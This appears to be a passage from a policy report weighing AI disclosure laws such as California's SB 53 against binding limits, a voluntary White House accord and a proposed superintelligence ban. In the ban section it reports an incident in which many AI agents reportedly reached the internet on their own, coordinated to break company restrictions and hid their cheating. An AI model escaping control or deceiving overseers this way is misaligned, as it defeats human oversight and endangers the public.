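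Bommasani and colleagues see three advantages in outside evaluators: they far outnumber those any company employs, come from more varied backgrounds, and have no commercial tie to the developer. But many now depend on the developer's permission. Companies' terms of service often forbid probing that safety research requires, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection. Bommasani and colleagues also expect verified disclosure to start a "race to the top", in which companies improve their safety practices because outsiders would notice if they fell behind.

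SB 53 by itself creates little of this market. The Illinois audits and California's new laws on verification organizations are better tests of this mechanism. Even a thriving audit industry could be of limited use if auditors do not have to test models, as in Illinois. The mechanism would work only if there were more evaluators who do not depend on developers' goodwill, and if different evaluators got similar results when testing the same model. Regulators could then write those tests into a rule. The German subsidies suggest that firms that earn their income from yearly audits might also defend the audit system against a simpler ban.

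### Companies that already measure

The last mechanism is companies' incentives. A developer that already tests for dangerous capabilities pays little extra when a law requires the tests, and may want its rivals to bear the same cost. Bommasani and colleagues add that verified disclosure could reduce a careful company's exposure to lawsuits. In climate policy, California's utilities got used to pollution rules over several decades and later invested in renewable power. In 2010, utilities and renewable energy companies helped defeat a ballot measure that would have effectively repealed the state's greenhouse gas rules.

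Reactions to SB 53 partly fit this account. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports that Anthropic supported the bill early, while OpenAI and Meta gave it mild support and warned against a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic has since backed the stricter Massachusetts bill, but it was in favor before SB 53 imposed any duty on it, so the law cannot have changed its mind. Companies that dislike a patchwork may also support a disclosure law hoping it will be the last one.

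The comparison with climate policy is weakest on the cost of limits. Subsidies made clean power cheaper, so later limits on emissions cost companies less. A limit on releasing a model would cost its developer sales, and testing the model does not reduce that loss. Disclosure could therefore reduce opposition to mandatory testing without reducing opposition to release limits.

Good evidence would be a company that opposed a limit, then dropped its opposition after it had to report, citing the systems it had built to comply. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* suggests another route for climate policy, in which the first measures support investment in new technology to create the strong interest groups that early policy lacks. For AI, that might mean public money for safeguards and testing tools, which would lower the cost of meeting a limit more directly than a reporting duty does.

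### The argument from feasibility

A defender can grant that all four mechanisms are uncertain and still support a disclosure law, arguing that the realistic alternative is no law. Technology companies fought SB 1047 hard, and its sponsor, state Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53 only after the veto. Pahle and colleagues argue more generally that when some obstacles cannot be removed in the short run, the best available policy is a second-best one. They cite the political scientist Paul Pierson, who thinks governments can sometimes jump straight to a new regime but rarely do.

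How much this proves depends on the odds. Suppose a disclosure law is worth *D* and a binding limit is worth *L*. Let *p* be the chance of getting the limit within some period without the disclosure law, and *q* the chance with it. Passing the disclosure law is the better choice if

*D* + *qL* > *pL*, or equivalently *D* > (*p* − *q*)*L*.

If a limit is worth ten times as much as the disclosure law, passing the disclosure law is a mistake only if it lowers the chance of a limit by more than ten percentage points. When that chance was only 3 percent, it cannot fall that far, so passing the law is the better choice even if the critics are right about crowding out. When it was 40 percent, crowding out could make the law a mistake. If the mechanisms above work, they raise *q* above *p*, and the two goals do not conflict. The formula leaves out timing and quality. A later limit is worth less,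 and one based on better evidence may be worth more.

The feasibility argument therefore assumes that a limit originally had little chance of passing and that advocates cannot raise that chance by holding out. If sponsors replace a strict bill with a disclosure bill whenever companies object, companies have a strong incentive to object. The best evidence on both points would be what happened to strict bills in legislatures that have no disclosure law, including how close the votes were and what reasons governors gave for any veto.

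Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is weaker evidence than it seems that California can't enact binding limits. Both chambers had passed the bill, which included limits. According to the United States Studies Centre, Newsom objected that it overreached and applied strict standards even to basic AI functions. He might have vetoed a narrower limit too, but he never had to decide on one. The obstacle in 2024 was his signature, and his term ends in January 2027.

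## Two further positions: disclosure is enough, and prohibit now

Defenders of transparency-first laws see disclosure as a first step toward further regulation, which critics fear will never come. Two other groups reject this step-by-step approach. One thinks regulation of frontier AI should stop at disclosure, or at voluntary commitments that outside auditors check. The other wants to outlaw the most dangerous systems now, without waiting for what company reports might show.

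### Why disclosure might be enough

The first argument for stopping at disclosure is that rules written early are often wrong. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praises SB 53 in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* for avoiding rigid technical requirements and pre-release approvals. It points out that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behavior in AI models, and it wants legislators to build rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms".

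Its best example is a weakness in SB 53, which identifies frontier models by the computing used to train them, although developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, as the foundation says it often has, then in four years a company could match one of today's covered models with an eighth of the computing. The law would not cover that model but would still cover older, weaker ones. Under a disclosure law, the public would lose some reports as a result, whereas a law that bans releases could keep a harmless model off the market while a dangerous one goes on sale.

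The second argument is that liability and reputation already restrain companies. Victims can sue a careless company, and its published safety framework helps them show what it knew and promised. Business customers can switch to a competitor. These pressures work reasonably well for ordinary harms, such as a chatbot giving a bank's customers false information, but much worse for the catastrophes that SB 53 covers. The damages from thousands of deaths could exceed everything the company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than the size of the harm would justify. The victims of a biological attack may also never have been its customers, so they could not have put pressure on it by switching to a competitor.

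The third argument is that compliance costs weigh most on smaller firms. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.01 percent for one that earns $50 billion. Waiting for approval, if required, would also hurt a start-up with a single product more than a rival with dozens. But the three state laws already exempt smaller companies from most duties, and a binding limit could do the same. The cost argument is therefore mainly about which companies a limit should cover. An exemption would leave a gap, because a small company could still build a dangerous model.

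The Reason Foundation's arguments support the position that disclosure is enough, but it does not fully hold that position. It calls SB 53 a better first step than SB 1047, wants California to keep updating the law's definitions, and expects the reports to help legislators refine their rules. It also worries that large developers will create "bureaucratic sludge" by filing quarterly risk summaries even when nothing has changed, and it thinks legislators might then turn to "heavier tools". Critics who warn of symbolic compliance usually expect the opposite, that empty reports will satisfy legislators. California's Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing anonymized summaries of incident reports in 2027, which will give legislators something to react to.

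### The White House accord

The closest thing to this position in practice is an agreement signed on September 29, 2026, which the administration calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it with executives of six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), OpenAI (Greg Brockman), xAI (Elon Musk) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang). The text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, describes four "layers of controls and audits" for each company:

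1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the model from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
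4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, but they agreed on no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company therefore decides what its controls should achieve, and the auditor checks whether they achieve it.

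The accord requires less disclosure than SB 53. None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything or report to a government, so the auditor's findings can stay with the board. The accord does go further than SB 53 on outside audits.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, another libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" and a path toward a self-regulation standard for frontier AI, though he thinks it leaves other questions open.

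A former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for national security risks, was much less impressed. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the negotiator observes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The pact uses "will" only in its promise to hold meetings. A government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove that a company broke a commitment worded that way.

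The text contains one firmer phrase near the end, where the signatories state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A voluntary promise can have legal consequences in the United States, because federal law forbids deceptive business practices and the Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. Facebook settled such charges in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the settlement. The commission could try the same approach with an AI company that announced outside audits and never hired an auditor.

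This route has two weaknesses. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, only for breaking the order that follows. Facebook was fined seven years after its order. The commission can also enforce only what a company promised, and a company that hired a lenient auditor and ignored a dangerous capability might not have deceived anyone. The state laws that hold developers to their own frameworks share this second weakness.

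In 2023, fifteen companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden's administration. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action". Biden's executive order on AI followed within weeks, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. The 2026 accord is vaguer about what comes next, saying that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Even if Congress did so, the four layers would become an audit duty that no one could use to stop a release.

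The critics' argument about crowding out depends on someone telling legislators that the existing measures are enough, and the accord's signatories have the influence to do that. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, Zuckerberg wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" that the labs' technology will work as intended. This is the kind of reassurance that Hartzog warned the Senate about, but the quotation shows only what one signatory hoped people would believe. Another signatory, Amodei, was not satisfied with the accord for long, since he published an outline for binding federal legislation two months later.

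People who want disclosure to be the end state also value a disclosure law differently. The earlier comparison, in which passing the law is better if *D* > (*p* − *q*)*L*, used a positive *L*, meaning that a binding limit would do good. For someone who expects a limit to do more harm than good, *L* is negative, and a disclosure law that lowers the chance of a limit has an additional benefit. A bill like SB 53 can therefore win votes both from people who hope it will lead to limits and from people who hope it will prevent them. The vote count does not show which group is larger, and the law's sponsors may not know either.

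### The bill to ban superintelligence

Six days before the accord, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Superintelligence usually means a theoretical AI system that far surpasses human abilities. The bill goes well beyond anything in the three state laws:

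| Part of the bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence |
| Pause | Development of models trained with 10^25 or more operations stops until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place |
| Approval | Companies then need a federal charter, submit plans before development and wait for approval before release |
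| Dangerous capabilities | The department bans systems with "precursor characteristics", such as helping to design weapons, deceiving humans or modifying their own functions |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison for individuals, and forced dissolution for companies |
| Other countries | The United States seeks international agreements and uses export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad |

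The pause would begin at once, and its threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). The penalty for companies is what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that dissolves the company and permanently ends its business (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

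Supporters of a ban start with the risk of losing control of AI. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites a July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Supporters argue that developers who cannot contain today's systems should not build more capable ones.

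They also argue that developers will not stop voluntarily. In the same statement, they quote Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as having promised to halt or pause if their models outpaced their safeguards, and claim that none of them has taken "meaningful steps" to honor this. That claim was too broad by late November, when Anthropic said it had delayed work on its next model by at least six weeks. But the delay was voluntary, and no law required it. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

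Some employees of the leading AI companies agree. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who predicts that the current path will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". His statement is little evidence of how many of his colleagues share this worry.

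The deeper argument for prohibition is that gradual regulation depends on learning from mistakes. A legislature can read accident reports and tighten aviation rules because flying continues after a crash. If an AI system could permanently take control away from people, the first serious failure might leave nobody able to tighten the rules.

### Definition, verification and foreign developers

The bill's definition of superintelligence is hard to apply, and its sponsors have already changed it. An early summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's chatbots arguably fit, since they match many people at writing code, translating and passing exams. By the day of introduction, the sponsors' press release,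 reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, had narrowed this to a system that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Someone would still have to list the domains and decide which humans to compare the system with, and this vagueness is a particular problem in a law that can send people to prison.

The list of precursor characteristics creates a similar problem. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents in the July incident tried to hide their cheating and coordination. If that counts as deceiving humans, the ban on precursors might already cover systems that companies use internally. The bill would then restrict existing AI much more than its title suggests, though supporters may welcome this.

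The pause avoids this problem, because companies can count the operations in a training run. Runs of that size also need large data centers, which are hard to hide. But the count becomes a worse guide to capability as efficiency improves, for the reasons the Reason Foundation gave about SB 53. After enough improvement, a company could build a prohibited system below the threshold, and the department could find out only by testing it.

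Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, consider case-by-case regulation doomed because nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers. They were criticizing Amodei's proposals, which they feared would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, their argument also counts against half of the Sanders–Casar bill, because the new department would approve models case by case once the pause ended. Their argument supports keeping the pause until testing improves, but the bill would end it when the department has staff and rules.

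The most common objection in Washington is that a pause binding only American companies could let Chinese ones overtake them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Sanders compares reaching one to nuclear arms control and points out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That treaty shows that rivals can agree to limits, but both sides kept their weapons while they negotiated, whereas the bill would start the American pause before any talks had succeeded. The bill's export controls might slow foreign developers in the meantime, but its sponsors don't estimate by how much.

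The campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries to introduce bans like the one some British lawmakers want, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. National bans would reduce the risk to the countries that adopt them only if the countries with leading developers take part.

The American bill remained in committee in November 2026, and the Associated Press reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress elected in 2024. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also wants Congress to act on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". When a ban has almost no chance of passing, a disclosure law cannot lower that chance by much, so supporters of prohibition can back disclosure laws with little risk as long as they do not accept them as a substitute.

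They would still reject the choice between reporting now and limits later. A prohibition needs reporting too, since the department in the bill would monitor models throughout their development, but the reporting would start together with the limit. The summary of Sanders's earlier bill on data centers, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), also quotes a statement in which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and others call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". This reverses the transparency-first order. The limit would already be in place, and companies would have to produce enough evidence to have it lifted, instead of legislators having to gather enough evidence to justify it.

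## Does a modest measure weaken demand for a stronger one?

Reassurance is the easiest of the critics' four mechanisms to test by experiment, because researchers can check whether hearing about a modest measure reduces people's support for a strict one. Most such experiments concern environmental problems and voluntary action by companies, so they bear only indirectly on laws that require AI developers to report. The experiments grew out of an older theory about why companies restrain themselves.

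### Self-restraint as a way to head off regulation

The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett published a model of this behavior in 2000. In the model, people who want a strict law must spend time or money campaigning for it, and companies can make the campaign not worthwhile.

In a simplified version, a strict law is worth *B* to its supporters, a campaign for it costs them *C*, and the campaign succeeds with probability *s*. They campaign if *sB* > *C*. If companies voluntarily deliver a benefit of *v*, the law would add only *B* − *v*, so supporters campaign only if *s*(*B* − *v*) > *C*. With *B* = 100, *C* = 30 and *s* = 0.5, companies can prevent the campaign by delivering 40, which costs them less than complying with a law that delivers 100.

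In this version, supporters value the modest measure correctly. They get 40 for certain, whereas campaigning would have left them with 20 on average, an expected 50 minus the campaign's cost of 30. A modest measure can therefore reduce demand for a strict one and still leave its supporters better off. The critics of disclosure laws are right only if people also overrate the modest measure, treating something worth 5 as if it were worth 40.

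Companies in this model do more where a campaign is more likely to succeed. Innes and Sam (2008) found a similar pattern in the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 program, in which more than 1,200 companies pledged to cut emissions of 17 toxic pollutants by more than the law required. Companies were more likely to join if they operated in states with larger environmentalist constituencies. But companies have other reasons to join too. Companies in those states may also have had greener customers, and some voluntary climate programs began when there was no serious threat of regulation.

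In a 2019 article for Stanford GSB, the political economist Neil Malhotra wrote that companies may want to convince citizens, activists and politicians that they are already solving a problem, so that strict regulation seems unnecessary.

### Voters, activists and officials

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this on all three groups, using six issues that included overfishing of bluefin tuna, plastic packaging and neonics, a class of insecticides that can harm bees. Participants read arguments for and against a strict rule, such as a ban on selling bluefin tuna, and rated their support for it. They then imagined that companies had taken voluntary steps and rated the rule again. The study varied whether all or only half of the companies took part, and whether the steps were large or modest. In the tuna scenario, companies agreed to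 stay out of either 40 or 20 percent of the waters where the fish live.

The table gives the change in support on a 100-point scale, from the data in Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* The ranges cover separate estimates for the first, second and third issues each participant considered.

| Group | Participants | All companies take large steps | All companies take modest steps | Half the companies take either |
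|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group | 2,374 | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −1 to −3 |
| Signers of a climate petition | 1,722 | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 to +1 |
| Government officials | 923 | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 |

A further 608 officials considered intermediate levels of participation. Their support for strict rules fell by 1 to 4 points when about half the companies took part, 4 or 5 points at 75 percent, 7 to 11 points at 95 percent and 12 to 16 points when every company did. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in the working paper that preceded the article, reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined. In the published version, they say more cautiously that the effect was strongest then. Few industries could get every company to join, but frontier AI has few companies, and most of the leading American developers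 signed the White House accord.

The activists' answers partly match the reasoning in the model. When all companies joined, large steps reduced activists' support for strict rules by 4 to 8 points more than modest steps did. A sample of 1,708 American adults also became less supportive of strict rules, but they did not distinguish between large and modest steps. The adults' response fits the critics' account better, because it suggests that the public responds to an industry acting together, regardless of how much the industry does.

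Asking the same person twice can produce a change by itself, since people may guess what the researchers expect. Malhotra and colleagues checked this in 2018 with about 4,000 more adults, some of whom answered only once, and found about the same effects. The scenarios were still hypothetical, and nobody told participants that the voluntary steps were inadequate, as a campaign group would in a real debate. Only 9 percent of the officials invited to the first survey and 6 percent of those invited to the second completed it, and at least three-quarters of those who responded worked in local government.

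One of the six issues comes close to disclosure. Participants considered a ban on genetically modified foods and then imagined that food companies had agreed to label them. However, these labels were voluntary, and the main estimates show little about labels specifically because they combine all six issues.

### Later experiments find smaller or opposite effects

Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two preregistered experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste before giving their opinion of a law requiring refundable deposits on bottles. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. Some participants also read that Coca-Cola favored or opposed such a law. The pledges made the company seem more moral and credible but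 did not make its stance more persuasive. If that holds for AI, a developer with a good safety reputation may not find it much easier to persuade the public to oppose a limit.

In the second experiment, the researchers chose conditions that should have made opinions easy to change. They used neonics, a little-known subject on which Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect, and described Walmart's efforts to reduce their use, with support from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. They also gave everyone arguments against regulation. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 when they compared separate groups and about 5 when they compared each person's answers before and after.

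Kim and colleagues think two effects partly canceled each other out. People who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, and this belief was associated with more support for regulation. They were also more likely to think that someone was already fixing the problem, which was associated with less support. Critics of disclosure laws describe this same reassurance, so it may occur even where the net effect is small.

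These results are compatible with those of Malhotra and colleagues, who also found almost no effect when only some companies acted. The findings conflict on industry-wide action. Kim and colleagues repeated that part of the neonics experiment and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the scenario, support fell by less than two points, a borderline significant result. One possible reason is that people had by then heard so much about corporate responsibility that they learned little from another pledge. But Malhotra and colleagues had found the usual drop in support in 2018, so any such change would have to be recent. For now, an industry-wide pledge could plausibly reduce public support for a strict rule by anywhere from almost nothing to more than ten points.

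In two studies, Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that when companies announce politically contested practices, such as selling cage-free eggs, public support for legislation can increase, depending on people's political orientation. Kim and colleagues describe the increase as moderate and strongest among conservatives. According to Dana and Nadler, earlier theorists, including Egorov and Harstad, had mostly asked how such corporate action changes companies' own lobbying.

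This result may differ from Malhotra and colleagues' because the studies asked about different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about legislation that would require all companies to do what some were already doing, whereas Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the voluntary steps. SB 53 resembles the legislation Dana and Nadler asked about, since several developers had published safety frameworks before California required them, while a ban on releasing dangerous models resembles the stricter rules. Both findings could therefore hold for AI, with voluntary frameworks making it easier to pass a law that requires frameworks and harder to pass a binding limit.

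Swiss researchers have also found that modest measures can reduce demand for stronger ones. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) concerns companies' conduct in other countries, where the laws of their home country mostly do not apply. But in a Swiss survey on the same subject, respondents who compared several possible rules preferred the stricter ones. They favoured mandatory public reporting over regular talks between companies and the authorities, and liked liability for damage abroad best.

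Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested whether accusing companies of greenwashing (exaggerating their environmental record) changes public demand for regulation. Of 2,112 Swiss adults, some read about the voluntary efforts of supermarkets or car importers, others read the same text followed by an accusation of greenwashing, and a control group read neither. The accusation made people think less of the companies' efforts but only modestly changed the policies they wanted. People on the political right, whose earlier views fitted the accusation least, were the most likely to respond by supporting new rules. These results make it seem less likely that exposing empty AI reports would lead the public to demand binding limits, though participants read about the efforts and the accusation in one sitting, and a long scandal might have a larger effect.

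### A weak policy next to a strong one

In these experiments the modest measure came from companies. Behavioral scientists have also tested a modest government policy, which is closer to a disclosure law. The policy was a *nudge*, which changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose. It enrolled households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The strong policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

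In their first experiment, with 201 people, 70 percent supported the tax when it was the only policy on offer and 55 percent when they could also adopt the nudge. When the researchers repeated this with 800 people, support fell by 8 or 9 points, and neither drop was clearly distinguishable from chance. A third experiment, with 802 people, tested whether participants simply disliked adopting two policies at once. Adding the green nudge cut support for the tax from 45 to 26 percent, but adding an unrelated nudge for retirement saving had no effect.

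Considering the nudge first also lowered support for the tax among people with policy expertise. In a survey of 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy, 76 percent of those who considered the tax first supported it, compared with 59 percent of those who considered the nudge first.

The researchers think nudges give people false hope that society can solve a problem without paying much. The first experiment partly supports this, since participants rated the nudge about as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. The critics' argument depends on people overrating modest measures in this way. People's own efforts may have a similar effect, since other researchers found that reminding people of energy they had already saved reduced their support for government action on climate change.

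A final experiment tested ways to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70 percent when people considered it first and 60 percent when they considered the nudge first. The 60 percent figure rose to 72 percent when the researchers added that the nudge would have only a small impact on total emissions, and to 73 percent when they instead explained that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes. Neither explanation made the nudge less popular.

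Supporters of both disclosure and limits could try the same approach. A governor who signs a disclosure law could state that it gives officials no power to stop a dangerous release, as Newsom came close to doing when he said SB 53 does "not enough". If the nudge results carry over, such a statement would protect demand for limits without reducing support for the disclosure law. Companies and legislators who want disclosure to be the last step have no reason to say this.

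### What the AI surveys can tell us

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, three months after Newsom signed SB 53. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose repeatedly between two invented proposals whose features varied at random, which shows how much each feature matters to them. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

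Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. People in the United States, China, Germany and the United Kingdom all preferred rules written by governments to rules written by companies. Even the less popular options, including rules written by companies, got average ratings above the middle of the scale. No feature distinguished a duty to report from a limit, so the results do not show which one people would prefer.

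The polling company Verasight asked about both transparency and binding limits in a June 2026 survey of 1,690 American adults, reported in *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Of those surveyed, 89 percent said developers should have to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, and 89 percent wanted independent reviews of those systems. In addition, 81 percent said the government should be able to block the release of a system found to pose a risk, including 83 percent of Democrats and 80 percent of Republicans. Since 11 percent did not support publication and 19 percent did not support a power to block releases, at least 70 percent must have supported both. Most Americans evidently do not see reporting as a replacement for a limit when asked about each in turn.

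These surveys cannot show whether support for binding rules has fallen since the first state laws passed, because they asked different questions of different samples and neither repeated a question from before September 2025. Verasight's 81 percent shows that demand for a limit was still high almost six months after SB 53 took effect, but it might have been higher or lower without the law.

Polls of support do not test whether a modest measure weakens demand for a stronger one, even when repeated over many years. If support for limits rose from one year to the next, a disclosure law could still have held it back while a frightening incident pushed it up. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy, where public opinion has been very sensitive to accidents and perceived risk. To isolate the effect of a law, researchers need to compare two groups who have lived through the same news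 and differ only in what they have heard about the law.

Verasight's survey included one split-sample comparison, on another subject. Verasight asked a random half of the sample about a proposal to move half of AI companies' stock into a public fund, and asked the other half about the same proposal with Senator Sanders's name attached. Support was 69 percent without his name and 64 percent with it. A pollster could just as easily mention SB 53 to only half of a sample to test whether it changes support for a stronger measure.

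### Why a legal duty differs from a pledge

Kim and colleagues list four beliefs that voluntary action can change: how credible the company is, how much the public needs regulation, how feasible regulation is, and how serious the problem is. A disclosure law would probably affect all four differently.

Signing a voluntary pledge can make a company look responsible, much more than obeying the law does. But in Verasight's survey of Americans, only 9 percent thought AI companies propose regulation out of a genuine wish to protect the public, while 43 percent thought their proposals mainly benefit the companies. A voluntary accord signed by AI companies may therefore reassure fewer people than a similar pledge would in a more trusted industry.

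A law could reassure people more by weakening the second belief, that further regulation is needed. In disputes over AI safety, 49 percent of respondents wanted the government to have the final say, while 15 percent wanted companies to have it. People who trust officials more may be more likely to assume that a law signed by a governor has dealt with the problem. A law also binds every company it covers, so it meets the condition under which Malhotra and colleagues found the largest effects.

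The other two beliefs could instead strengthen demand for a limit. A working law shows that the state can regulate frontier AI without driving the industry out, which may make a limit seem more feasible. A disclosure law also keeps producing information after it passes. A voluntary promise to recycle more plastic doesn't reveal that plastic is more harmful than people thought, whereas a developer's report might reveal that its model can help an amateur build a weapon. An experiment that mentions only the law, not the resulting reports, would miss this effect and be biased toward the critics' view.

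The tuna companies would have protected some fish, so a person who then cared less about a ban could have been weighing the benefits sensibly. But a disclosure law protects nobody directly, so a person weighing the benefits the same way should want a limit about as much as before. If support for a limit still fell after people read about such a law, that would be stronger evidence of false reassurance than anything in the environmental experiments.

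### An experiment that would test it for AI

None of these experiments tested a disclosure law for AI, but researchers could combine their designs to test one. They would randomly divide a representative sample into six groups. Everyone would read the same short account of the risks of advanced AI, then use a 100-point scale to answer Verasight's question about blocking a release.

| Group | What its members also read | What the group is for |
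|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The baseline |
| 2 | A description of an unrelated new law | Whether news of any law reduces the appetite for another |
| 3 | A description of the White House accord | The effect of an industry-wide pledge |
| 4 | A description of SB 53 | The effect of a disclosure law |
| 5 | The same, plus a sentence saying that officials cannot stop a release | Whether a correction removes the effect |
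| 6 | The same description as group 4, plus a worrying finding from a real company report | Whether disclosure can raise demand |

The sample must be large enough for a null result to be informative. In the Walmart experiment, 3 points amounted to about one-seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers need about 16 × 7², or roughly 800 people, in each group, and so about 4,800 in all. If support for a limit in group 4 were close to the baseline in a sample of that size, there would be little reason to worry about reassurance among the public. If support fell ten points in group 4 but not in group 5, that would support the critics on the mechanism, but it would also show that describing the law honestly was enough to fix the problem.

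Researchers should also ask participants whether they want to send a message to their state legislator, since in the economic theory modest measures weaken demand for stronger ones by discouraging people from campaigning. They should ask everyone again some months later, because the legislative sessions in which a limit might pass come long after news of a disclosure law has faded.

Even a large drop among the public might not change much. If reassurance lowered Verasight's 81 percent by 13 points, about two-thirds of Americans would still want the government to be able to block a dangerous release, and a majority that size has not produced a limit so far. The effect matters more among the people who draft bills and run campaigns. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, activists' support for strict rules fell more than officials' did, and a movement that loses its most committed members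 may stop pressing for a limit even if most voters still want one. Researchers should therefore run the same experiment with members of AI safety groups and with state legislators and their staff. If response rates are as low as the 6 and 9 percent in those surveys of officials, legislators' bills and votes since 2025 are likely to be better evidence about them than their answers.

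## The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program: disclosure without limits of its own

The opinion experiments recorded what people thought shortly after reading about a modest measure. The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program provides evidence over a longer period. Since 2010, it has required large industrial sites to report their emissions, but it sets no limit on them. The government meant to collect data first and use it for stricter rules later, which resembles the plan that defenders of SB 53 describe.

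### A step toward a price on carbon

In December 2007, Congress used a large spending law to fund the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write a mandatory reporting rule for most of the economy. According to *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023), the main purpose was to supply data for future rules, including a price on emissions, which had considerable support at the time. A government cannot charge for emissions or cap them without knowing who emits how much. Partly because of its experience with an older register of toxic releases, the agency also thought publishing the figures might lead companies to cut emissions.

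EPA proposed the rule in April 2009 and finalized it that October. It received 766 letters about the largest category of emissions, which comes from burning fuel at fixed sites. Most came from manufacturers who considered the requirements excessive. Environmental advocates sent seven, asking for more comprehensive reporting, and investors sent none.

### What the sites report

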